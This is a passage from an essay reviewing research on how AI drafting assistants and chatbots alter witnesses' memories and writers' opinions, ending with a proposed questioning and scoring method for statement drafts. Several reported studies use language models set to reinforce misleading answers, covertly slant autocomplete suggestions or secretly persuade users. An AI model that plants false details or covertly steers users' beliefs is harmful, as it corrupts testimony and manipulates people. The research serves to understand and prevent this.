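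Not everyone who changed their mind followed the false record. Stille and colleagues note that 57% of the people who missed the switch and later changed their choice picked the face they had wrongly seen as their own. Of everyone who missed the switch, about 31% moved to that face and about 23% moved to a different one, so a false record may unsettle a memory without replacing it.

The gap between 54% and 13% suggests that a signer who spots an error is fairly safe from it, though people who noticed the switch may have had better memories of the thief, which would have kept their answers steady anyway. The effect did not appear in a 2014 laboratory study by Sagana and colleagues, where only two of 37 participants changed their choice a day later, neither towards the false one. But hardly anyone in that study had missed the switch.

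### Corrections that fall short

Stille and colleagues' own experiment, with the filmed kidnapping, tracked each altered answer separately. Of the alterations that participants accepted, 68% reappeared in their answers to a later questionnaire. Only 19% of the unaltered answers changed.

The participants corrected 61% of the altered answers. They had marked their answers on a line 96 millimetres long, and they put a corrected mark back in exactly the same place only 17% of the time. The new mark was on average about 8 millimetres from the original, in either direction, and in 64% of corrections it was closer to the alteration than the original had been. The scale may explain part of this, because the original marks seem to have been mostly near the ends of the line, which left a careless correction more room to err towards the middle.

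If the pattern is real, it matters for anyone who edits a draft. A witness who wrote in their notes that they thought the light was red might read "The light was red" in the draft, find this too strong, and change it to "I'm fairly sure the light was red". The edited statement is still more certain than the notes, but it would look cautious if it were compared only with the first draft.

### "Always knew it was him"

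Cochran and colleagues describe a criminal case that resembles their experiments. In August 2003 someone shot Sheryl Hilde and her husband while they were camping in Oregon, killing him. While badly injured, Hilde said at different times that the gunman was Samuel Lawson, a man she had seen earlier at the campsite, that he was the pilot of the rescue helicopter, and that she had not seen the attackers' faces. Two days after the shooting, medicated and unable to speak, she failed to pick Lawson out of a set of photographs. The police then asked her leading questions until she indicated that he was the gunman.

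Several weeks later, Hilde had no memory of that interview. The police had her review her answers, and she came to believe, and then to remember, that Lawson had shot her. At trial she said she "always knew it was him". The jury convicted him in 2005, and prosecutors dropped the charges in 2014.

The record was probably an accurate account of what Hilde had indicated, and nobody altered her answers afterwards, but much of its content had come from the police. A witness who answers an assistant's leading questions and later rereads the chat could be in the same position. One case can't prove that the record persuaded Hilde, and she had mentioned Lawson before the police questioned her, so something else may have persuaded her.

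### A memo from the company's lawyer

The experiment in the ICC report tested something closer to a business witness's preparation. Kimberley Wade, a psychologist at the University of Warwick, recruited 316 adults, many of them lawyers or managers. They read about a printing company that hired a flooring company to lay new tiles. Some imagined being managing director of the printing company, others imagined running the flooring company, and a control group had no role. The participants then read a transcript of a meeting between the companies.

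About two days later, the participants learned that the tiles had cracked under printing machines that rolled around the factory. The dispute depended on whether the flooring company's representative could have seen the machines moving when he came for the meeting. He could not, because everyone had gone straight to an upstairs office. Next, some participants received a memo from their own company's lawyer. The printers' lawyer wrote that the visitors could clearly see the machines moving, and the flooring company's lawyer wrote that they could not. Wade then asked everyone to answer as a witness, honestly and from memory.

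Without a memo, 66% of the people who had imagined running the flooring company correctly said that the representative could not have seen the machines move, compared with 43% of those on the printers' side. With the memo, the figures were 78% and 29%. The memo moved both groups towards the answer that suited their company, which made the flooring side more accurate and the printers' side less accurate.

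Answers to a second question, about whether the printers had agreed to a $20,000 surcharge, showed no statistically significant effect. The memos did not mention the surcharge, so they couldn't have changed those answers, but Wade had expected people's imagined roles to affect them. She thinks the question was too hard, since only 38% of the control group got it right and guessing would have produced about 33%.

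A drafted statement is more direct than these memos, because it is written in the witness's voice and states what they saw. But the participants only imagined being at the meeting, and some may have reasoned that their lawyer knew the facts better than they did. The experiment shows that a document from one's own side can change testimony, but it doesn't show that the memos changed anyone's memory.

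### A chatbot that agrees with the witness

Chan, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024), in *Conversational AI Powered by Large Language Models Amplifies False Memories*, tested whether an AI interviewer misleads witnesses more than a questionnaire does. They showed 200 people a silent, two-and-a-half-minute security video of an armed robbery and randomly assigned them to four groups. One group went straight to the memory test. The other three first answered 25 yes-or-no questions, five of them misleading, through a survey, a scripted chatbot or a chatbot run by a language model.

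One misleading question was whether there was a security camera in front of the store "where the robbers dropped off the car", though the robbers had come on foot. The scripted chatbot moved on after each answer, but the researchers had told the language model to agree with people and reinforce what they said. When someone answered yes, it replied that they were correct and that the camera had probably recorded the robbers' vehicle, and it praised their attention to detail.

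The table shows how many of the five false details people accepted as true in the memory test, on average.

| Before the memory test | Straight afterwards | One week later |
|---|---|---|
| No questions | 10.8% | 20.4% |
| Survey | 21.6% | 29.2% |
| Scripted chatbot | 26.8% | 28.4% |
| Language-model chatbot | 36.4% | 36.8% |

The scripted chatbot did not mislead people significantly more than the survey did, so a chat window by itself seems to make little difference. The language model's agreement and added detail probably had more effect. The model's effect was still present after a week, although the gap between its group and the people who had answered no misleading questions shrank from about 26 percentage points to 16. The latter group made nearly twice as many errors after a week as they had at first.

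People who talked to the language model were also about twice as confident in their false memories as people who were asked no questions, and they were still the more confident group a week later. Confidence in true memories hardly differed between the groups. This is a problem for a court that treats a witness's certainty as a sign of accuracy.

The experiment probably overstates the danger from an ordinary assistant, because Chan and colleagues wrote the misleading questions themselves and told the model to reinforce the answers. They also introduced the chatbot as a police interviewer, which gave people a reason to think it knew about the robbery. Still, an ordinary assistant could do the same thing by accident if it asked a question based on a wrong guess and then thanked the witness for the helpful detail.

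### Reading a summary or talking about it

An assistant can mislead a signer through the draft or through the conversation that leads to it. Pataranutaporn, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues (2025), in *Slip Through the Chat*, compared these two routes using a news-style task rather than testimony. They had 180 people read an article. Some then read an honest or misleading summary of it, some discussed it with an honest or misleading chatbot, and the rest did neither. The misleading summary increased false memories, and the misleading chatbot increased them significantly more.

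The summary is more like a finished draft, and the chat is more like the questions and answers before it. If the result carries over to testimony, a rule that covers only the signed statement would miss the chat, which is the more harmful part. A witness could chat with an assistant, then write the statement in their own words and still describe a memory that the chat had changed. However, Pataranutaporn and colleagues designed their chatbot to slip in false information, as a malicious one might, so the experiment can't show how often a well-meaning assistant would do the same.

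### An AI police report with mistakes in it

Spearing, Garreffa and colleagues (2026) ran the experiment closest to AI drafting, reported in *Reducing the impact of AI-generated misinformation on memory and perception*. They gave 432 people an accurate summary of a domestic violence incident. A day later, the participants read an AI-generated police report about it, either accurate or containing false details, and then took memory tests. People who had read the false details remembered the incident significantly less well, and their view of what had happened also changed. The effect was especially strong in people who identified with the police.

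As safeguards, the researchers tried having people look for errors in the report and showing them body-camera footage of the incident. Both helped, but some of the effect remained. In the journal article, Spearing and colleagues call the safeguards "largely effective" at reducing the damage, while their conference abstract, *Can Current Safeguards Protect Against Misinformation In an AI-Generated Police-Incident Report?* (Spearing, Garreffa and colleagues, 2026), says they gave "partial protection".

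Someone looking for errors will keep comparing the report with what they remember, whereas someone deciding whether to approve it can stop once it seems about right. The previous day's summary had also been accurate, so people had a sound memory to compare the report with. A witness who saw a junction for two seconds may have no such memory.

Footage does not always protect people from a misleading report either. In *Believing is Seeing*, Jones, Crozier and Strange (2017) studied misleading reports by human officers, with some participants also watching body-camera footage. According to Discover's *Even with police body cam footage witnesses can be misled*, the false report misled people even when the footage did not support it. As in the newer study, those who identified more with the police relied on the report more. An officer reading an AI draft about their own incident presumably identifies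 strongly with the police.

### Whether an earlier account protects the memory

Another possible safeguard is to have witnesses give a full account before they see any draft, as Stanley suggests for police officers. The ICC review recommends doing this immediately after the event, because recalling it strengthens the memory and makes later errors easier to spot.

But the evidence is mixed. Stille and colleagues cite several studies in which recalling an event first made people *more* open to false information. This has happened only when the first test asked specific questions that the final test repeated. An account in the witness's own words may therefore be safer than a questionnaire, though it will probably leave more out.

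### Remembering, believing and going along

When a person repeats a false detail in one of these experiments, their memory has changed only if they really remember the detail. They may instead remember nothing about it and trust the document, or remember the truth and not want to contradict themselves or the researcher.

Several of the designs make politeness an unlikely explanation. Cochran's participants took part online, with no researcher present to please. Stille and colleagues wrote their final questions in a different form, so that people couldn't just repeat an earlier mark, and asked them to report what they remembered of the film. All but three of these participants had also corrected at least one altered answer in front of a researcher. However, the final questionnaire came straight after people had explained their altered answers, so some may still have wanted to be consistent.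 Chan and colleagues' second test came a week later, when that pressure should have been weaker.

It is harder to rule out that people simply trusted the document. Someone told by a police chatbot that the robbers had a car might reasonably believe it without picturing one. The line-up experiment does more to rule this out because people had to pick a face from six, although they may have recognised the thief's face from the false record instead of the slideshow.

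There is also evidence that the original memory often survives. The ICC review reports that people make fewer errors when warned, before the memory test, that they have received misleading information. A warning couldn't bring back a memory that no longer existed, so at least some of these people must have kept the original. In earlier work, Sagana and colleagues found that people could be fairly accurate about their original choice after someone altered the record of it.

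The difference matters in court. A witness who only believes there was a cyclist may admit it when a lawyer asks how they know. One who seems to remember the cyclist will say "I saw him" and will appear to meet the American requirement of personal knowledge. A warning about AI drafts did little to make people edit them, but a warning given just before testimony, along with the original notes, might help a witness tell belief from memory.

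### Watching a film and living through something

The participants in these experiments watched or read about events that happened to other people. People's memories of their own experiences could be harder to distort, because those events mattered more to them and gave them more to remember.

Other research suggests that personal experience gives only limited protection. In a 2011 study that Cochran describes, Harald Merckelbach and colleagues had people rate how often they suffered from 90 psychological symptoms. The researchers raised two of each person's ratings by two points on a five-point scale and asked the person to explain them. About 63% accepted both changes. A week later, these people rated the altered symptoms higher than the others, while people who had objected did not. People know their own symptoms firsthand, but they often have to guess how frequently they worry, and a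 guess is probably easier to shift than a memory of one afternoon.

Researchers have also changed memories of real public events. In one study cited in the ICC report, people adopted false details about a terrorist bombing. In their study of altered answers about past misconduct, such as stealing bikes, Cochran and colleagues report signs of an effect on memory five to six weeks later.

People can even come to remember whole events that never happened to them. Chan and colleagues cite a combined analysis of eight studies, with 423 participants, in which researchers suggested a false event from the person's past. About 30% formed a false memory of it, and another 23% accepted it to some degree. The false-memory rate rose to 46% when researchers included details about the person's own life, asked them to imagine the event and showed no photograph. A first-person draft based on someone's notes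 also includes details about their life, and reading a vivid one may lead them to imagine the scene. However, the suggested events were from childhood, and a witness who reads a draft the day after an event has a much fresher memory to compare it with.

### The missing experiment

In all these experiments, researchers planted the errors and made sure that people encountered them. That is a sensible way to learn how an error affects memory, but it doesn't show how often signers misremember events because of a draft in practice. The assistant has to make an error, the signer has to miss it, and the signer then has to remember the false version as true. A model's own errors may also have different effects from planted ones. Some will be so odd that people notice them immediately, while others will match what the signer would have expected to happen.

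No published experiment seems to have followed people from living through an event to signing an AI-drafted statement of it and later taking a memory test. The nearest study of AI writing, *The AI Memory Gap* (2025), finds that people misremember which ideas and texts they produced with AI and which without. This source monitoring error could matter when a court asks, months later, which parts of a statement came from a chatbot, but it doesn't show whether the writer's memory of the event has changed.

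The missing experiment would not be especially difficult to run. Researchers could stage a minor incident, such as an argument in a waiting room, and have everyone who saw it write down what they remembered. Some witnesses would then write and sign their own statements, while others would sign statements that an ordinary AI assistant had drafted from their notes, with any errors left in. A few weeks later, the researchers would test both groups' memory of the incident and ask where each detail came from. The group without AI drafts is needed for comparison because writing and signing any statement can affect memory, even one entirely in the witness's own words.

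## Can a draft change what the signer believes?

Suppose the witness to the collision also thinks the junction would benefit from a camera, and asks an assistant to write a letter to the local council. The assistant writes that the junction is a death trap and that only a camera will stop drivers running the light. The witness finds this a bit strong but sends it anyway. A month later, a friend asks about the junction, and the witness says that only a camera will solve the problem.

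The witness may remember the collision exactly as before. Only their opinion has changed, and people are free to change their opinions. The draft may have contained a good argument that the witness hadn't thought of. The change is more troubling if the witness never weighed the argument and now believes they always held the opinion. The change also matters to readers. A university that asks applicants why they want to study chemistry, for example, hopes to learn what they thought before a chatbot gave them a reason.

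### Believing what you have said

Psychologists have long suspected that people come to believe what they say. In 1978 Tory Higgins and William Rholes had people read about a man called Donald and then describe him, without naming him, to someone who supposedly knew him and either liked or disliked him. People slanted their descriptions to suit the listener, and their own memory of Donald later had the same slant. This *saying-is-believing* effect disappeared when people expected to describe Donald but never did. If the same holds for AI drafting, rewriting a letter to suit the council should affect a signer more than sending a draft that the assistant has already tailored.

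In his *self-perception theory*, Daryl Bem proposed that people without a firm view work out what they think partly from what they have done, even without an audience. On this theory, the witness would conclude from having sent an angry letter that they must be angry about the junction. The shift should be smaller if they remember that the assistant chose the angry words, because somebody else's words are poor evidence of one's own feelings, although sending the letter was still the witness's own act.

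According to Leon Festinger's theory of *cognitive dissonance*, people feel uncomfortable when what they do conflicts with what they believe, and they can relieve the discomfort by changing the belief. A draft should then change the signer's belief only if they notice that it goes further than they would. A signer who can blame the assistant has another way to relieve the discomfort, and may not need to change their mind.

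In a standard test of cognitive dissonance, people write an essay against their own view, some feeling free to refuse and others feeling they have little choice. *When replication fails* (2024) explains that the theory predicts more attitude change in those who feel free to refuse. A team of 39 laboratories ran this test on 4,898 people and found no significant difference between the two groups. However, people who had argued against their own view did differ afterwards from people who had written about something neutral, which suggests that writing the essay had an effect. Other researchers have suggested that the laboratory setting, or changes in people since the original studies, could explain why the predicted difference did not appear.

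If free choice matters so little, an employee who has to send a drafted letter could be affected as much as someone who wanted to send it.

### A slanted assistant

*Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues, 2023) looked for this kind of shift in people writing with AI. The study asked 1,506 Americans to reply to a mock online discussion about whether social media is good for society. About a third wrote unaided. The rest had an autocomplete tool, run by OpenAI's GPT-3, that suggested continuations whenever they paused, which they could accept word by word. For one group, hidden instructions made the tool suggest text arguing that social media was good for society, and for the other, that it was bad.

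People who used the tool were about twice as likely to argue for the position it suggested as people who wrote unaided. They wrote 63% of their sentences without accepting any suggested text and took only 11.5% entirely from the tool, so they didn't simply let it write for them. Those who hurried were influenced most, but the effect was still clear in people who spent four to six minutes on five sentences.

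Participants then answered a survey. Of those who had written with the favourable tool, 45% said that social media was good for society, compared with 35% of those who had written unaided. The critical tool had a similar effect in the other direction. Both shifts were about a fifth of a standard deviation, a measure of how widely answers vary. The opinions in the posts had shifted by about half a standard deviation, so a reader who judged the writers' views by their posts would have overestimated how much those views had changed.

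Few participants noticed the slant. Ten percent of those who probably already agreed with the tool said its suggestions were unbalanced, compared with 30% of those who disagreed with it. *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions* (Waldron, 2023) reports that the researchers repeated the experiment with another topic and got a similar result.

The experiment had two gaps. Jakesch and colleagues did not ask participants for their opinions beforehand, because stating a view might have committed them to it. They also had no group that read the tool's arguments without writing alongside it, so reading the arguments might have been enough to persuade people.

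### Testing, fracking and the death penalty

In March 2026, a team that included Jakesch and was led by Sterling Williams-Ceci of Cornell University published two experiments in *Science Advances* that filled both gaps. The science writer Eric Dolan describes them in some detail in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (2026).

In the first, 1,485 people wrote a short essay about standardised tests in education. One group wrote unaided. Another received suggestions of about 24 words at a time from GPT-3.5, which the researchers had set to favour the tests. A third read a list of the AI's arguments before writing but got no suggestions. Afterwards the researchers asked everyone about several issues, most of them unrelated, to hide what the study was about.

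People who had written with the suggestions ended up nearly half a point closer to the AI's position, on a scale from 1 to 5, than people who had written unaided. That is about half the distance from "not sure" to the next answer. The suggestions also had a stronger effect than the list, so new information can't be the whole explanation. But timing may account for some of the difference, because people saw the list before they started writing and kept getting suggestions as they wrote.

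About 30% of the people shown suggestions accepted none of them, and their attitudes also shifted toward the AI's position. Because they chose to refuse the suggestions, they may have differed from the rest. But in Jakesch and colleagues' experiment, people who disagreed with the tool accepted less of its text. If the same was true here, the refusers should have ended up further from the AI's position.

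The second experiment measured the opinions of 1,097 people weeks before each wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for people with felony convictions, genetically modified organisms or fracking. GPT-4 supplied suggestions with a liberal or conservative slant, depending on the topic. In an example from Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, someone typed "In my view", and the AI continued that the death penalty should be illegal because it "violates the Eighth Amendment". People who received suggestions moved from their earlier position towards the AI's, while people who wrote without them did not move.

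About three-quarters of those who wrote with AI called its suggestions reasonable and balanced, Science News reports, and most people denied that it had influenced them.

### Why warnings didn't help

In the second experiment, the researchers warned some people about the AI's bias before they wrote and others straight afterwards. Neither warning reduced the shift. "We told people before, and after, to be careful, and nothing helped", says Mor Naaman, one of the researchers, in Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn’t just change how you write*. The team had expected the early warning to work because similar warnings have helped people resist misinformation. Warnings about AI's effects also didn't change how often people edited its text in the study of political paragraphs.

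Williams-Ceci told Dolan that the experiments could not show why people's attitudes shifted or, therefore, why the warnings failed. Besides dissonance and self-perception, she mentioned *biased scanning*, in which the suggestions bring one side's arguments to mind more readily. A warning might do little about that, because knowing that an argument came from a slanted source doesn't make it harder to recall. Self-perception would fit the late warning's failure less well, because people who learned that a biased tool had steered their essay had a reason to stop treating it as evidence of what they thought.

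The team wonders whether a warning needs to appear next to each suggestion as people write. A writer would then at least know which sentence to distrust.

### How a suggestion gets into someone's thinking

Interviews with writers give some idea of how people can absorb a view without noticing. Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026), in *Reactive Writers*, had 19 people write about social media with a slanted autocomplete tool, then reviewed a replay of the session with each of them. Many had started with ideas of their own, but a suggestion appeared as soon as they stopped to think. They began asking themselves whether they agreed with the sentence on the screen, rather than asking what they wanted to say.

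Participants found it easy to agree with the suggestions. One had planned to write mostly about the benefits of social media but accepted a series of suggestions about problems such as fake news and harassment because "they weren't wrong". Others accepted a general claim and then supported it with a story from their own lives. A student drafting a personal statement could easily do the same. If the assistant writes that volunteering taught them resilience, they may search their memory for an example and become more convinced that it did.

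The participants felt in control throughout because they could always delete a suggestion. One admitted moving away from a neutral position but didn't mind, because "if I disagreed with it, I could take it back". If signing makes the words the signer's own, signers should use a draft the same way, keeping what they agree with and deleting the rest. But people who are free to reject any sentence can still be swayed by a one-sided selection of sentences they find acceptable.

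Bhat and colleagues also analysed the records of 1,291 writing sessions from Jakesch and colleagues' experiment. When people saw at least one suggestion on a topic, such as loneliness, the odds of that topic appearing in their essay were about four times as high. Even counting only the text they had typed themselves, the odds were 1.65 times as high. This may be partly because the tool was continuing what people had written and would have picked up topics they had already raised. But the suggestions may also have changed what people went on to write themselves, which is one way they could have influenced people who accepted none of the AI's words.

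Suggestions can also provoke resistance. Two interviewees disagreed with the tool's suggestions so strongly that they wrote against them, though the suggestions still determined what they argued about.

### Signing a postcard you don't feel you wrote

Autocomplete users write much of the text themselves. Someone who asks for a complete letter may feel much less attached to it, and under some of the theories, this should make the letter less likely to change their beliefs.

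In July 2022, Draxler, Werner and colleagues (*The AI Ghostwriter Effect*, 2023) had 30 people each produce four postcards from an imaginary visit to New York and post them on a website. Each person wrote one postcard alone, changed up to 30 words of one that GPT-3 had written, chose one of three AI postcards, and received one that they could not change. People tended to say that the AI's postcards should belong to the AI rather than to them. Yet when they filled in the author's name, most gave only their own, and only six or seven of the 30 mentioned the AI on each of the three kinds of AI postcard.

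Draxler and colleagues call this the *AI ghostwriter effect*. It depended a good deal on the form people used to name an author. In a second study, 71 of 96 people selected the AI when the website included it in a menu of possible authors. Some people in the first study may not have thought of naming software as an author. Others left it out because they considered it a tool, or thought a friend would be offended to learn they hadn't bothered to write. People in the second study also received a postcard supposedly written by a person called Sasha, and 79 of them credited a human writer.

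The postcards described trips nobody had taken, so the writers had little reason to care about what they wrote. But the finding about ownership has some support from longer texts. In the essays on money and happiness, Abdulhai and colleagues found that people who relied heavily on AI were more likely than others to say the writing was not in their voice.

It isn't clear that feeling little ownership of a text would reduce a shift in belief. Self-perception theory suggests that it should, since people who think a text belongs to the AI have less reason to infer their own opinions from it. Dissonance theory is harder to apply because the text may feel foreign, but signing it is a public act, and people who hide the AI's part can't easily disown the words. If biased scanning is the cause, ownership should hardly matter, because people can remember an argument regardless of who wrote it.

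The people who accepted none of the AI's suggestions are the best evidence that belief can shift without attachment to the AI's text. However, they wrote their own essays and presumably felt the essays were theirs. Draxler and colleagues did not ask whether the postcards changed anyone's opinion of New York. A direct test would have people send complete AI letters on an issue, some after rewriting them and some without changes, and measure how much the letter felt like theirs and how far their views had moved.

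Careful signers are supposed to edit a draft, but editing may also change what they believe. In the first postcard study, people who felt more in control of the text also felt more ownership of it. A witness who softens a phrase in the letter to the council and adds an example will probably make the letter more accurate, but may also become more persuaded by whatever they left in.

### Assistants that nobody has slanted

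The most obvious objection to the autocomplete experiments is that the researchers built the bias in. Jakesch and colleagues chose a strong slant deliberately, to find out what such a tool could do. They had to insert a second hidden instruction partway through people's text, because otherwise the model's suggestions tended to agree with writers who argued firmly for the other side. An ordinary assistant might therefore reinforce a writer's opinion more than reverse it.

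That is only partly reassuring for the witness, who already favoured a camera. Röttger and colleagues found that AI-written paragraphs made people's political opinions look more extreme to readers, even though the AI had not been told to slant them. Ordinary drafting could harden writers' views if they come to believe these stronger versions, but the study did not establish whether they do.

Abdulhai and colleagues also used an ordinary assistant, GPT-4o mini, and let people use it however they liked. Of the 55 people who had access, 12 refused to have it write any of their essay. Heavy users' essays were more often neutral. The questionnaires before and after covered people's attitudes to AI and their own creativity, so they can't show whether the heavy users' own views about money had become more neutral.

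### How long the change lasts

Both autocomplete studies measured people's opinions soon after they finished writing. Dolan notes that nobody knows whether the shift lasts for weeks or builds up with repeated use. The closest evidence comes from conversations in which an AI tries to persuade people, where the effect fades at very different rates.

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), between 36% and 42% of the immediate effect of talking to GPT-4o remained after a month. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), the effect fell from 12.9 percentage points to 1.9 when researchers contacted people again, typically ten months later. A letter that changed someone's mind in the same way might have little remaining effect by the following year. But by then its recipient may have acted on it, or the sender may have written more letters like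 it.

The effects of writing could last longer than those of chatting, because people do more of the work themselves. In *The Ideological Turing Test for moderation of issue-based affective animosity* (2025), people wrote from the perspective of the side they opposed, without AI. About 68% had shifted their stance in the intended direction immediately afterwards, and 46% still showed a shift at a later follow-up. These figures count everyone who shifted, however slightly, so they can't be compared directly with the results for conversations. The writing groups were also small.

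In at least one study, using a persuasive chatbot repeatedly over a longer period had little effect on people's views. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, gave 3,160 people a chatbot for everyday use. For some of them, it covertly argued against their view of universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone) whenever the subject fitted the conversation. After eight weeks, their attitudes had moved by only 0.034 standard deviations. One openly persuasive conversation moved other participants by 0.36, about ten times as much.

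The main reason seems to be that the subject rarely came up. Of the people with the persuasive chatbot, 40% never had a conversation that mentioned it. This doesn't happen with a drafting assistant, because the user chooses the subject and asks for text about it. In another part of the study, Velez and colleagues paid people to discuss social media with the chatbot. When it had instructions to be positive, their views moved by 0.168 standard deviations, close to the shift Jakesch and colleagues found on the same subject. Three weeks later, a shift of 0.101 remained.

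### Opinions people care about

Participants in the autocomplete experiments also had to write about assigned topics. Jakesch and colleagues picked social media partly because few people have entrenched views on it, and Bem's theory predicts the largest shifts on such topics. The later experiments weaken this objection somewhat. Many Americans have firm opinions about the death penalty, and the suggestions still had an effect across the set of topics that included it. But writing about the death penalty in a paid study is different from writing to a governor about an execution.

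Someone who writes to a council about a junction probably cares about it more than most participants cared about fracking, but they may still have no settled view on whether a camera would work better than a speed bump. Similarly, an applicant writing a personal statement may care a lot about getting a place but be unsure why they want to study chemistry. A draft may most easily change what people believe on the points where their opinions are least firm, even when they care about the result.

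Naaman told Science News that he now asks AI for help only after writing down his own thoughts, so that he knows the seed of the idea is his. Nobody in these studies tested whether this protects people's opinions. Writing first would at least give the witness a note of their own view, that the junction "could do with a camera", to compare with the letter about the death trap.

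## Training and testing an assistant to stay within what the signer knows

To build in Naaman's habit of writing first, an assistant could ask for the signer's account, save it, and keep the draft within it. No published system seems to do all of this for statements that people sign. Researchers have tested some parts, mostly on resumes, opinion paragraphs and research interviews. The rest of the design described here is a proposal.

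### What each document needs

An email usually needs very little. The assistant shouldn't invent reasons, such as a prior commitment, or remove an "I think".

A personal statement needs material that only the applicant has. If a student pastes in some exam results and asks for a page about overcoming adversity, the assistant should ask what the student has found difficult and what they did about it. If the student doesn't answer, the assistant should leave a gap in the draft, such as "[something you found hard, and what you did]". The gap must stay until the student fills it, unlike the "[cite]" in Hancock's declaration, which the model replaced with invented references.

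For testimony, the assistant should take a full account through open questions before drafting. It should keep "I think" and "my neighbour said" in the draft, then have the witness confirm the claims one by one. A gap in the draft is riskier here because the witness may guess to fill it. If the witness doesn't remember what the car hit, the statement should say so.

### Letting the witness talk first

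The *cognitive interview* is a well-tested way to take an account. Two American psychologists developed it in the 1980s as an alternative to hypnosis. In *Evaluation and Field Implementation of the Cognitive Interview*, Fisher and Geiselman (1988) list its four instructions to witnesses, which are to picture the surroundings and recall how they felt, report everything however unimportant it seems, go through the events in different orders, and think about them from different perspectives.

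In three laboratory experiments, the method produced about 25% to 35% more information than a standard police interview, with no more errors. In *The Cognitive Interview*, Memon, Meissner and Fraser (2010) reviewed 25 years of studies and found a large increase in correct details and a small increase in errors, but no increase in made-up details.

Fisher and Geiselman also listened to 11 recorded interviews by robbery detectives in Miami. The typical interview had three open questions and 26 short ones, such as "How tall was he?" The detectives interrupted every witness's opening account, typically after 7.5 seconds. Short questions get short answers and miss anything the interviewer didn't think to ask about. Fisher and Geiselman therefore recommend starting with an open question, letting the witness finish, and only then asking about specific gaps.

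A text box has an advantage here, because it can't interrupt. But an assistant can still ask bad questions once the witness has finished.

| Open question | Leading question | What the leading question supplies |
|---|---|---|
| What do you remember, from the beginning? | Did the blue car run the light? | That the car ran the light |
| What can you tell me about the traffic light? | Was the light red? | The colour |
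| How do you know about the car's speed? | You saw it speeding, didn't you? | That the witness saw it |

A question can also plant a detail it doesn't ask about. In one of Fisher and Geiselman's experiments, two men interrupted a class and took a projector. Two days later, the students answered written questions, including whether anything was hanging out of one of the men's backpack. The backpack was blue, but some students read about "the green backpack". The researchers later asked for its colour directly, and they tested a name and a pair of trousers the same way. On average, 60% of students answered correctly when the earlier question had contained the right detail, and 10% when it had contained a wrong one. The cognitive interview gave only partial protection, narrowing that gap from 60 percentage points to 40.

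An assistant shouldn't copy every part of the cognitive interview. In a study of children aged 7 to 12, 31 of the 51 details they made up came from the instruction to take another person's perspective. Fisher and Geiselman still recommended that instruction for adults, but a written statement shouldn't include the signer's guesses about what someone else saw.

Asking people to "report everything" also needs care. Horry et al. (2020) reviewed a version of the interview that witnesses complete alone, the closest parallel to typing an account for an assistant. It typically produces more correct details but also more incorrect ones, perhaps because people lower their threshold for reporting. The interview script in *It Takes Two* includes an instruction to give every little detail, "but please don't guess", and an assistant could easily say the same.

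A model may not follow instructions about how to ask questions. In *When the Interviewer Is a Bot* (2026), researchers told an OpenAI voice model to ask one question at a time, but it asked several things at once in 28.7% of the turns where it asked a question. If an assistant asks about the light and the car's speed together, and the witness answers "red, fast, I think", nobody can tell whether "I think" applies to both answers or only to the speed.

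### Confirming one claim at a time

After drafting, the assistant could show the witness each claim beside the words it came from and ask, "How do you know this?" If it has no words to show for a claim, it should delete the claim and, if the statement needs that information, ask an open question. Asking the witness to confirm that there was a cyclist would suggest the cyclist again. Under Practice Direction 57AC, lawyers should not fill gaps by proposing content for the witness to approve.

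Nobody has tested this kind of confirmation on witnesses. Takano's resume reviewer did best on the errors that a specific checklist item covered, which is encouraging. But a long statement might contain a hundred claims, and people may start clicking "yes" without reading.

Some of the interface has been tried on ordinary writing. Zhang, Bu and Dhillon (2026), in *Who Owns the Text?*, recommend five design patterns for preserving a writer's sense of authorship:

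- offer suggestions only when the writer asks
- keep each suggestion short
- match the writer's own style
- present the AI as a coach on tone and audience, not as an author
- show suggested text in a different colour until the writer accepts it

In one study, 176 people wrote an email alone, a proposal with AI suggestions, and a cover letter with suggestions from a coach called Emma. On a seven-point scale, they felt about one point less ownership of the proposal than of the email, and 0.85 points less of the cover letter. Matching suggestions to a sample of the writer's own prose increased feelings of ownership by 0.43 points.

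The study properly tested only the style matching. The coach appeared only with cover letters, so her effect can't be separated from the effect of the document type. The other three patterns were the same whenever people had AI help, so the study can't show what effect any of them had.

A writer can also feel that a text is theirs without knowing that it is true. Style matching increased the share of AI text that people accepted by about five percentage points. In testimony it could do harm, because an invented detail in the witness's own style would be harder to spot. The coloured text is more useful, but in this editor it turned black once the writer accepted it. Zhang and colleagues suggest permanent marking as a future feature, which a signer would need when checking a draft a day later.

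### Scoring a draft

A developer also needs to measure whether an assistant stays within the signer's knowledge. The test below is a proposal that borrows from existing tests.

1. The tester writes a source account with known gaps and lists facts that are absent but tempting. For the collision these include a victim, the car's speed and the weather. Some accounts should also come with a record, such as a police log.
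2. The assistant questions a simulated witness who knows only the facts in that account, and then writes a statement. The tester varies the request, since "make it convincing" may produce different errors from "tidy this up".
3. The tester splits the statement into single claims and labels each one. A claim is *stated* if it appears in the witness's account, *documented* if it comes from the record, *inferred* if it follows from either with some guesswork, and *invented* if it has no basis in them.
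4. For every claim that has a source, the tester checks whether the draft kept its basis of knowledge and its speaker. Where the witness gave a view of their own, the tester also checks the certainty.
5. The tester counts the points from the account that the draft left out, and the leading questions the assistant asked.

Here is the result for "I saw the blue car speed through a red light and hit a cyclist".

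| Claim | Label | Certainty | Basis of knowledge | Speaker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The car was blue | Stated | Kept | Kept | Kept |
| The light was red | Stated | Raised | Kept | Kept |
| The car was speeding | Stated | Not scored | Changed from told to saw | Changed from neighbour to witness |
| The car went through on red | Inferred | Not scored | Changed from worked out to saw | Kept |
| The car hit something | Inferred | Not scored | Changed from worked out to saw | Kept |
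| It hit a cyclist | Invented | Not scored | Not scored | Not scored |

One of the draft's six claims is unsupported. The draft raised the certainty of one of the two claims on which the witness gave their own view. Of the five claims that have a source, it changed how the speaker is said to know three and changed the speaker of one. It left out two of the five points in the notes: the bang, and that the witness looked up only afterwards.

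The assistant asked no leading questions, but only because it asked no questions at all.

These scores shouldn't be averaged. A test for inventions alone would pass five of the six claims, but only the claim about the car's colour is unchanged. For testimony, a sensible standard would be no inventions and no changes to certainty, basis or speaker. A routine email could pass with a small change of tone.

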